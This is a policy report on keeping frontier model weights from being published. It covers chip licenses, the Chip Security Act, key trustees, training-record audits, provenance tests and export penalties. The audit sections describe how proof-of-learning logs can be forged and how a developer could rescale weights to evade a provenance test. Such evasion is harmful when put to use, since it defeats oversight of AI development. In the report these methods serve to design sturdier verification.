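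These are still designs, and no one appears to sell an AI chip with a guarantee processor. However well engineered, a license built into new chips can't stop older chips from running a readable copy of the weights. K3's published files would fit in the memory of 20 H100s, and a great many H100s without a built-in license already exist. Licensed chips help only if a covered model's weights never exist in readable form outside them, starting with the first checkpoint.

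### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to putting any such mechanism into US law. It would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps BIS detect smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other chip measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the measures needed and that the combined text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

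The Commerce Department could accept on-site inspections, company attestations or location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with trusted servers. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to exchange a signal with a server in Singapore, while a chip near the server would need less than one. To fake a location in Singapore, a smuggler would have to leave the chip's secret key there.

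Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, compared five kinds of location check. One of them told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that only physical inspections and signal timing were currently reliable enough. Signal timing was at least as cost-effective as inspections in all of the more than 10 million simulated scenarios. However, it is accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough to identify a country but not a building.

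In March, the chip industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

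None of this keeps weights in place. A chip can stay where its license requires while its owner uploads a model to a public website. A more relevant provision in the Senate version, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would have the Commerce Department spend up to a year studying further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. The department could then require them within two more years. If the final text keeps this provision, chips that allow this verification might become compulsory around 2029 or 2030.

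The bill's supporters have ruled out going further. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The quoted words only keep BIS from relying on the Act to demand such a mechanism, though the Fund describes them as a prohibition. A chip that stops working when its license expires has a kill switch in the ordinary sense. A supplier and a customer could still agree to one by contract.

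### Who would hold the key

Every lock needs a key holder who is willing to say no to the developer. The obvious candidates all have drawbacks.

| Key holder | What speaks for it | Why a developer would object |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its work goes on as before | It wouldn't, because it could unlock and publish the weights whenever it liked |
| Cloud provider | It already runs the machines | Some providers sell competing models, and any provider could withhold the key in a dispute over bills |
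| Chip maker | It can build the check into the hardware | One company would have power over models worldwide, and its government could order it to use that power |
| Government agency | It can punish a breach | Officials could shut down a model for political reasons |
| Independent trustee | It has no stake in the model's success | The trustee would need to be available day and night and would attract thieves |

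The objection to a government holding the key is strongest outside the United States. After the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, a developer in Abu Dhabi would have good reason to fear that an American agency with the key might cut it off overnight. The developer might accept a trustee in a third country that both governments trusted.

A trustee is the best choice for a release condition, provided that it can't open the weights alone. It could hold half of the key and the developer the other half, so that a thief would need to steal both. For daily use, the trustee's computers would automatically issue temporary permission to approved machines. If the permission lasted a day, a failure at the trustee could take the model offline for all its users within a day. If it lasted a month, the developer would have time to deal with a failure, but could also keep running the model for up to a month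 after breaking its promise. A month seems better, since the condition is meant to prevent publication, and cutting off the developer's own service does little to prevent that.

Approving software is harder. Researchers change their training code many times a day, and each change produces a new fingerprint. If the trustee had to examine every version, work would become very slow and an outsider would see the developer's most valuable secrets. The trustee could instead approve one small program that controls what leaves the machines, and let researchers run any code they like there. Researchers could still study and retrain the weights, but they would need permission to take a copy elsewhere or try the weights on another provider's machines.

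That restriction also raises the developer's most serious commercial objection. Part of the value of owning weights is being able to move them to a cheaper data center, and a lock means the developer needs permission to do so. The contract should therefore require the trustee to approve, within a few days, any new provider that meets the security standard, and give the old provider no say.

The developer would also want a guarantee that it can unlock the weights when the ban on publication ends. The trustee should have to release its half of the key on that day, without anyone's consent, and a second institution should keep a sealed copy of that half in case the trustee goes bankrupt. Otherwise, a temporary ban could become permanent because a trustee in another country stopped responding.

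## Checking a released model after training and answering a breach

Suppose a customer finishes a covered run in January under a contract that forbids publishing the weights for a year. In April, an anonymous account posts a large model with an unfamiliar name on a file-sharing network. The cloud provider has to decide whether the model came from that run and whether the customer is to blame. If the condition is part of a chip license, BIS faces the same decision. Most of the useful evidence will exist only if the parties agreed to collect it before training ended.

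### Fingerprints deposited during training

The easiest evidence to collect is a set of hashes. A developer saves checkpoints throughout training anyway, and the contract can require it to hash each one immediately and send the hash to the trustee, who records the date. A hash is typically 32 bytes long, so the hashes of a hundred checkpoints fit on a page. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash, but someone who already had a copy of the file could use the hash to confirm that it was the recorded checkpoint. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) prevents this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. For a release condition, the trustee should hold these numbers under seal, since otherwise it couldn't check a leaked file without help from the developer it suspects.

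The developer can also combine the hashes of many checkpoints into a single hash with a Merkle tree, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) do in *SciCheck*. The developer can later prove that one checkpoint belongs to the set without showing the others, which helps if a court needs to see only one.

When the suspicious file appears, the trustee hashes it and compares the result with the recorded hashes. If one matches, the file is identical to one the customer had on a recorded date, which settles its origin. A mismatch shows very little, because even rounding the weights changes the hash, and most people who share large models round them first.

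The trustee should therefore also keep an encrypted copy of the final weights, so that a tester can round them by the usual methods and see whether any of them reproduces the leaked file. For a model of Kimi K3's size, a hundred checkpoints from which training could resume would take up about 1.7 petabytes, because each has to include two running averages for every weight as well as the 5.6 terabytes of weights. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the monthly cost is about $34,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of the run. The archive is also another place where a thief could steal the model.

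### Training records that someone can re-run

Xia and colleagues point out that a valid hash doesn't prove that anyone performed the training behind it. A customer could use 60 million chip-hours to train the model it intends to release and 9 million on a decoy, then deposit only the decoy's hashes. The provider's invoice would still show 69 million chip-hours, so the customer would need a training record that accounts for all of them.

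Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a complete scheme for checking such records. At random moments, software built into each chip would pause the work, hash the part of the weights in the chip's memory and store the hash where the owner couldn't alter it. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in fake weights just before each hash. The owner would keep a transcript of the training, with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their hashes and demand a transcript that accounts for each one. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

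Shavit calculated that if a company owned 100,000 chips and each took a snapshot about every ten days, inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month. Catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 770 inspections a year. Covering ten million chips worldwide at that lower threshold would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors each examining a thousand chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

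Chips don't take such snapshots yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that logging weights on the chip was one to five years away. Until then, a provider has to rely on the records the customer keeps.

#### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to test those records. The developer logs its checkpoints and the data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps on the same data and measures how far the result is from the next logged checkpoint. The verifier prioritizes the steps that changed the weights most. The method works if forging a log takes more computation than honest training.

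Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers found forgeries that take less computation. These exploit the verifier's tolerance for small errors, which is necessary because the same training step gives slightly different results on different chips. A forger can take the finished weights, invent a path of checkpoints leading back to a random start, and construct data that seem to produce each small step. If the verifier looks mainly at large updates, the forger can also keep the fake ones small.

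*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added checks against the attacks known at the time, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error during training. Re-running a segment remains the decisive test, but it takes too much computation to apply to more than a small part of a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests limiting the forger's resources, because a verifier who knows how much computing power the developer had can assume it had no more than that to forge a record. This suits a cloud provider, which has the customer's invoices, but it fails if the customer forges the record on another company's machines.

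#### What newer methods can do

Xia and colleagues removed the tolerance for rounding error by controlling the arithmetic strictly enough to reproduce 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A forger therefore could not pass off a false result as rounding error. They used a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The developer seals its records before the auditor chooses at random which steps to repeat. If 10 of 200 steps are false and the auditor checks 10, it has only a 41 percent chance of picking at least one false step.

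They also tried using unusual values in the developer's own records to choose which steps to check. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent when the cheating involved changing the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When the cheating involved skipping updates, which left few unusual values, the guided audit took 38 percent longer than a purely random one. An auditor who doesn't know how the customer would cheat should mostly pick steps at random.

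Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the random method. If a share *s* of the segments is fake and the auditor re-runs *k* of them, the chance of catching the forgery is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Suppose the 58-day run on 50,000 chips consists of 10,000 segments and a tenth are fake. Re-running 22 random segments gives a 90 percent chance of finding a fake one and takes about three hours on the same machines. If only 1 percent are fake, the auditor needs 230 segments, or about 32 hours. The contract should reserve this time before the customer gives up the machines, because the exact method depends on repeating the same arithmetic. The experiments behind the formula used very small models, with at most 500,000 weights.

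*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check a model throughout training. A program running beside the training job projects the weights onto a fixed set of random directions at every update, hashes the result and adds it to a signed chain of records. It also re-runs about 1 percent of the updates during training. Anyone with the final weights can later test whether they belong to the chain. On models of up to 2 billion weights, the method detected nearly every meaningful change to the training data and slowed training by at most 19 percent, which would add up to 11 days to a 58-day run. The method depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the checking program, which Liu and Sharma present as an engineering assumption.

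K3 has 200 times as many weights as the largest model in any of these tests. The methods are promising enough to try in a contract, ideally on a few days of a large run, but a provider can't yet rely on them for an entire run.

### Comparing two models

A posted model may be a fine-tuned version of the original, a merge of it with another model, or a new model trained on its answers. A provenance test looks for traces of the original that remain in such models.

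A tester that has both sets of weights can compare them directly. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) measures the overall size of the weights in each layer, then calculates how closely two models' layer-by-layer profiles match. The paper tests this on more than 110 pairs of open models. Its method and three older ones all gave high scores to models that started from the same base, and its method perfectly separated those pairs from models that only belonged to the same product series.

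A developer that expected this test could disguise its model by doubling the numbers in one matrix of a layer and halving those in the next. This would distort the profile without changing the model's answers. The tester should also compare the directions in which each matrix stretches its input, as Chen and colleagues do, because rescaling doesn't affect them.

A tester can also check a suspect model using only its answers, which is necessary when the model runs behind a website. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in an unusual and stable way. The tester selects 40 of these from a pool of 3,000 and puts them to the suspect with the options in different orders. A fine-tuned version of one small model matched the original's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10. Building the set took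 under five minutes, and testing a suspect took 38 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged, rounded and distilled ones. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, the method caught 86 of 98 related pairs (87.8 percent). They didn't test it against a developer that was trying to evade it, and they warn against using the score as the only basis for enforcement. That warning is justified, because a tester that compared 200 new open models a year with 30 covered ones would make 6,000 comparisons and could expect about 60 false matches.

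| Test | What it needs | Sample | Errors | How it copes with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Both sets of weights | More than 110 pairs | None in separating shared-base from same-series pairs | Handles fine-tuning, but deliberate rescaling could distort the size profile |
| Zhang and colleagues | The original model and the suspect's answers | 770 pairs | Misses 12 percent of related pairs at 1 percent false alarms | Sample includes fine-tuned, merged, rounded and distilled models |
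| Rawat and colleagues | Teacher's text, the suspect and an earlier version of the suspect | 19 distilled models | Misses 6 of 19, with no false alarms for familiar teachers and 5 in 19 for unfamiliar ones | Made for distillation |

Other tests use facts that only the original developer knows. Developers shuffle their training data, and models memorize examples seen late in training better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this pattern to test whether a suspect model, or the text it produces, is statistically independent of a particular training run. Because the shuffling is random, a tester can calculate how likely a match is by chance, which a judge would find easier to weigh than a similarity score. The trustee would need the order of the data, which is another good reason to seal the training records.

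Long further training doesn't necessarily remove the traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint that still identified a model's ancestor after further training on children's stories or computer code. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares which rare facts two models get right and which errors they share. This comparison can't distinguish a model trained from scratch from one built on an older base and then heavily changed. The distinction would matter under the sample clause, which also counts the compute used to train any earlier model whose weights the customer reused.

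#### Distilled models

A distilled model contains none of the original weights, so the tester must look for signs that it learned from the original's answers. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) score how well the suspect model predicts text written by each possible teacher model, then subtract the score of an earlier version of the suspect model. A large improvement for one teacher suggests distillation from that teacher.

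In experiments with three teachers, the test detected 13 of 19 distilled models. It caught all 12 that had learned from the two reasoning models, which write out their working, and one of the seven that had learned from an ordinary chat model. It produced no false positives when its threshold was set using students of the same teachers, but it identified the wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases when the teacher was new to it. In a separate trial, it correctly identified the teacher of seven public models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but its accuracy fell to zero when it was given only R1's final answers. Users can't see the full reasoning of most leading closed models, although a trustee with the weights could generate it.

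A second problem is that the sample clause covers only models trained *mainly* on a covered model's outputs. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the teacher's trace was detectable after 32 training examples. A positive result therefore shows that the customer used some of the teacher's answers, but not that it trained mainly on them. The drafter could extend the clause to any deliberate use of those outputs, or require the customer to open its data records to the tester after a positive result.

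The developer could also plant a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words, before anyone receives the model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many specialized parts. The watermark carried over to an ordinary model trained on 40,000 passages from the marked one, a process called distillation. The test falsely flagged unmarked control models slightly more often than the intended 1 percent. *Watermark Basins* (2026) ran its own distillation test and found a false alarm rate close to the chosen one. Rawat and colleagues note that further training can weaken or remove watermarks. A contract could still require one for every covered model, with the trustee holding the key, since it costs little and a careless copier may not remove it.

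### What the evidence can establish

A matching hash lets the trustee identify a leaked file as a particular checkpoint from a particular run. If the model has been modified, an expert with a strong provenance test and the customer's sealed weights can say that it very probably descends from that checkpoint. The training records can show how many operations went into training the checkpoint, and so whether the condition applies.

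A test, like an audit, can't rule out a secret copy. A clean result in April shows only that nobody had posted a recognizable version by then.

It is also hard to show who released the weights, because the file could be the same whether the customer, a spy or a careless partner posted it. The customer can improve the evidence by giving each named recipient a copy with its own watermark. Something like this seems to have helped the French developer Mistral in January 2024, when a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked a rounded and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Its hash would not have matched the original's. But a watermark identifies only the copy, and someone may have stolen that copy from the recipient.

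The sample clause makes the customer liable for giving or offering the weights to outsiders, or for poor security, so the provider would have to prove one of these without having seen what happened. It would be fairer for the contract to presume a breach if a covered model's weights become public during the ban, unless the customer produces complete access logs and shows that it met Schedule A. An honest customer with good records could do this, and a customer could not escape liability by claiming to have lost its logs.

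### What a provider can do

On the first day the provider should download and hash the leaked file, ask the trustee for a comparison, and tell the customer in writing to preserve its logs. The next step is to suspend service if the contract allows it, though most large negotiated contracts would need a new term to do so. Suspension is useful because the customer may be training a successor or storing more checkpoints on the same machines.

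Suing for damages is a weak remedy because courts compensate the injured party for its own loss, and a cloud provider loses almost nothing when its customer publishes a model. The people the model might harm are not parties to the contract. The contract can set a sum in advance, but American courts enforce it only if it is a reasonable forecast of the provider's loss rather than a penalty. The provider could justify a moderate sum by listing its real costs, such as the investigation, the tester's fees and any trouble with its own chip licenses.

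An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, helps most before a release. A provider that learned of a planned publication could ask for an order within days and argue convincingly that the harm would be irreversible. After the release, a court can still order the customer to delete its upload, hand over its logs and withhold unpublished checkpoints. But the order wouldn't bind people who had already downloaded the file, and a court in the customer's country might not enforce it.

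### Licenses, blacklists and fines

BIS has stronger tools. It can suspend or revoke the license. It can also issue a temporary denial order, usually for 180 days and without a hearing first, that bars a company from dealing in American exports, and it can propose the developer for the Entity List. Officials from several departments vote on additions to the list. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, so they could list a developer without proving who leaked the weights.

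Listing a company cuts it off from American chips but doesn't stop it from releasing models. Zhipu, for example, has kept releasing open models since BIS listed it.

The Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS impose civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation to $374,474 as of January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS doesn't have to prove intent. Willful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. General federal law also allows criminal fines of up to twice what the offender gained.

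The maximum civil penalty for breaching a weight condition depends largely on which transaction counts, because it is the greater of $374,474 or twice the transaction's value. If the transaction is the release itself, the maximum is $374,474, since a developer that posts its weights charges nothing for them. If the transaction is the shipment of chips that came with the condition, the maximum for 50,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would be $3 billion. BIS would surely argue for the shipment, and the license should state explicitly that the shipment is the transaction.

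Actual penalties fall well below the maximum. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei without a license, which was about a seventh of the roughly $2.2 billion maximum. In July 2025 the chip design company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling its tools to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million. Both cases ended years after the sales began, but a leading open model may be ordinary within months.

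The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement in November that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration. The statement doesn't explain the comparison, but it probably doesn't refer to total fines, because eighteen times the Biden-era Seagate settlement alone would be more than $5 billion. The departments also reported charging 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. These figures suggest a greater willingness to prosecute, but they concern hardware, which investigators can count and seize.

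### BIS abroad and the Megaspeed inquiry

BIS conducts end-use checks abroad, in which officials visit a site to see whether the goods are there and the buyer is using them as it said. In recent years it has completed one to two thousand a year across all controlled products. The think tank CNAS reported in 2023 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS also normally needs the host government's cooperation. An officer can match the serial numbers on a rack of servers with a shipping list in an afternoon, but checking a condition on model weights would mean reading access logs, testing files and questioning engineers, which few inspectors are trained to do.

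BIS's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how such an inquiry proceeds even when it concerns hardware. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring suggested that somebody was diverting chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement of November 16, 2026, announced no charges against the company.

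According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning to the country, and inquiries continue. Breaching an American license condition is not automatically a crime in the country where the data center is located. Publishing a model is legal almost everywhere, so foreign police would have even less reason to act on a breach of a weight-release condition.

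How the case was handled has become a political dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the Commerce Department's conduct. Senior House Democrats asked for records on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The departments did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials in their statement.

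The case took at least several months to reach an on-site visit and was still open about two years after it began. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the request for records. A supplier can act faster than a prosecutor because it can refuse a customer on suspicion, without proving a crime. A weight condition should therefore require the chip seller to pause deliveries as soon as the trustee reports a match. In November, BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and it could make the same pause a condition of those licenses.

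### When a penalty deters

A developer that cares only about money will keep its promise if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. Seagate's fine was more than twice BIS's estimate of its profit. By this rule, a fine of twice the profit deters only a seller who expects a better than even chance of punishment.

The following example uses invented figures to show how the parts fit together. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by publishing its model now instead of waiting until the ban ends. The tester has a 90 percent chance of tying the model to the covered run. If it does, the provider or BIS has a 50 percent chance of showing that the customer was responsible, or 80 percent if the contract presumes a breach. Each sanction then has its own chance of taking effect.

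| Sanction | Size | Chance of suffering it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine as large as Seagate's | $300 million | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 13.5% | $40.5 million |
| Loss of access to new chips | $800 million | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% | $288 million |
| Deposit held by the trustee, with a presumption of breach | $300 million | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 72% | $216 million |

The fine is far too small to deter this developer. It would have to be almost $1.5 billion, and a startup worth less than that couldn't pay it. A three-year delay would weaken the fine further, cutting the expected loss to about $23 million if the developer discounts the future by 20 percent a year.

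Losing access to chips deters developers because a supplier can cut them off quickly and they can't avoid the loss by hiding money. The $800 million figure assumes that the developer needs the next generation of chips and can't get them elsewhere. The deposit works with a smaller sum because the trustee already holds the money, and it costs an honest developer little more than the interest. An American court might treat forfeiting a deposit under a private contract as an unenforceable penalty, so it would be safer to put the forfeiture rule in a law or a license.

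The 50 percent is the most useful number in the table, because raising it to 80 requires only better records and a sentence in the contract, and increases every expected loss by more than half. The calculation also depends heavily on the $200 million gain, which nobody outside the developer can estimate well. The gain could be much larger if a government was paying for the model or the founders believed strongly in open release.

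### After the weights have spread

In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone shared the files through BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating.

Removing the main copies still limits access somewhat. Most people get models from a few large sites, which could refuse uploads whose hashes match the leaked files and run a quick test like that of Zhang and colleagues on the rest. This might keep casual users from getting the model, though determined ones would find it elsewhere. Cloud companies could also refuse to host the model, which would help if it is too big for most people's own machines. Neither measure would do much to limit the use of a model that fits on a laptop.

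The better use of the first days is to prepare the people whom the model could harm. If the sealed tests show that the model is unusually good at breaking into computers, the tester can tell software companies and government security agencies which kinds of attack to expect. The trustee can let defenders use the original model on its servers to search their own systems for flaws that attackers could find with it. The contract should authorize both steps in advance, since the customer might otherwise object that the test results are confidential.

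The provider and BIS can still influence what the developer does next. The developer may have stronger unpublished checkpoints, and it will need many chips to train a successor. They can demand a larger deposit before the next run, keep the weights on the provider's machines until the ban ends, or refuse to supply the developer at all.

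## Which developers such conditions would not reach

Whether a weight-release condition reaches a developer depends mostly on where the developer gets its computing power, because a supplier's threat to withhold the next order works only if the developer needs that order. Google designs its own chips, the Chinese developer Moonshot has reportedly looked for machines in Thailand and Europe, and Huawei makes chips that no American license covers.

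### Where developers get their computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. These figures are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Even so, 60,000 H100s running at about a third of their top speed would perform 10^26 operations in about two months, so any of the five could train a covered model with a tenth of its computing power or less.

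| Source of computing power | Examples | What could bind the weights | What does so in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centers | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | A law, or a chip maker's sales contract if the developer buys its chips | Nothing known |
| Cloud partners | OpenAI, Anthropic | The cloud contract | Microsoft's terms for OpenAI's open models |
| Rented machines abroad | Moonshot, according to US officials | The data center's export license | A license requirement for large rentals to Chinese companies, with no general term on weights |
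| Chips outside US control | Meituan, by its own account | Chinese law | Nothing that a foreign supplier can enforce |

Google is the hardest American developer to bind. It holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designs itself. It doesn't depend on a cloud provider or need an export license for a data center in the United States, and no outside seller could attach a condition to most of its chips. Meta and SpaceXAI buy chips from Nvidia, which could write a condition into the sale but has publicly defended open weights. Meta is the more important of the two because it published the Llama models. It rents some machines from CoreWeave, but it could train an open model on its own machines.

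Chip owners outside the United States are easier to reach. The chips that G42 and Humain are buying for the Gulf have to cross a border, so BIS can attach a condition to the export license.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so conditions in their cloud contracts could bind them. Those conditions would no longer apply if the companies moved from renting to owning. Both are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing power, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

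These five are also not the only companies that could train a large model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds a lot of capacity outside the top laboratories. A newcomer such as Reflection can rent some of it, and can choose the provider that scrutinizes its customers least.

### The chips behind Kimi K3

Moonshot is a more useful test because it publishes some of the strongest open models and is short of chips. It had to pause new sign-ups after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Interconnected.

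Outsiders know little for certain about the hardware Moonshot used for K3. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese firms.

Bloomberg later saw financing documents for another deal, described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. K3 was already public by August, so it can't have been trained under this deal. The deal is also small, covering 256 chips at the usual eight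 per server, or about 640 H100-equivalents. Running at a third of their top speed, these chips would need almost a year and a half to perform 10^25 operations.

Bloomberg estimated that the price was about four and a half times the going American rate. If the documents are genuine, a leading open developer was willing to pay that much for Nvidia chips when it could have used Chinese ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of banned chips into China, and those come with no conditions.

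Moonshot's demand for chips is growing. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the line that includes the B300 and GB300, for a much larger successor to K3. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported in early November that the company was seeking remote access to chips in Europe, which US law did not then restrict. The November 2026 rule on remote access now requires the data center to get a license for large enough rentals.

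That license is probably the best opportunity to bind a leading open developer, since Moonshot wants the machines and the operator wants to keep buying American chips. But BIS can attach conditions only to a license it grants. If it refuses, Moonshot will train K4 on whatever else it can find, with no commitment about the weights. Denying China chips therefore conflicts with attaching terms to them, and US officials have mostly chosen denial.

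The United States also has some leverage over Moonshot's income. Interconnected points out that the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it finds a national security risk, and these would include the contracts that K3's license requires resellers to sign. Blocking them could make publishing the weights less profitable for Moonshot, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the weights.

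### Chips made outside US control

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that its campus in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 working Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

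In a race to build the most capable model, 7 percent is a large handicap, but it matters much less for a weight-release condition, because a developer needs only enough chips to train one model worth publishing. At the 34 percent utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed for H100s, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. If Huawei's chips achieved half that utilization, the run would take twelve weeks. The campus probably serves many customers, and a developer would need most of it for the whole run. Even so, one Chinese site could already train a model above the usual threshold without American chips.

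Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, the cluster would equal 38,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. Outsiders cannot easily establish which chips DeepSeek used for V4, so analysts have had to rely on public disclosures, supply-chain data and engineering estimates.

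Chinese developers still prefer foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they can't. A promise not to publish weights would make Western chips less attractive to a company whose business depends on publishing. The company would weigh what it would lose by keeping the promise against the extra cost of training on Huawei's chips. A twelve-month ban could easily lead it to choose Huawei, since its model might be ordinary after six months.

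The supply of Chinese chips limits how many developers can avoid the conditions by using them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If BIS approved sales on that scale, most of China's new computing power would come with the January promise about weights. So far, Nvidia has reported approvals only for small amounts.

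### Cheaper training

Developers with few chips can also wait. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a model that requires a covered training run today will later be possible to train without one.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary a lot, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that agree fairly closely. They find that the required compute halves every six to eight months, or falls three- to fourfold a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), puts the gain from algorithms at about threefold a year, although the price of running a model at a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition.

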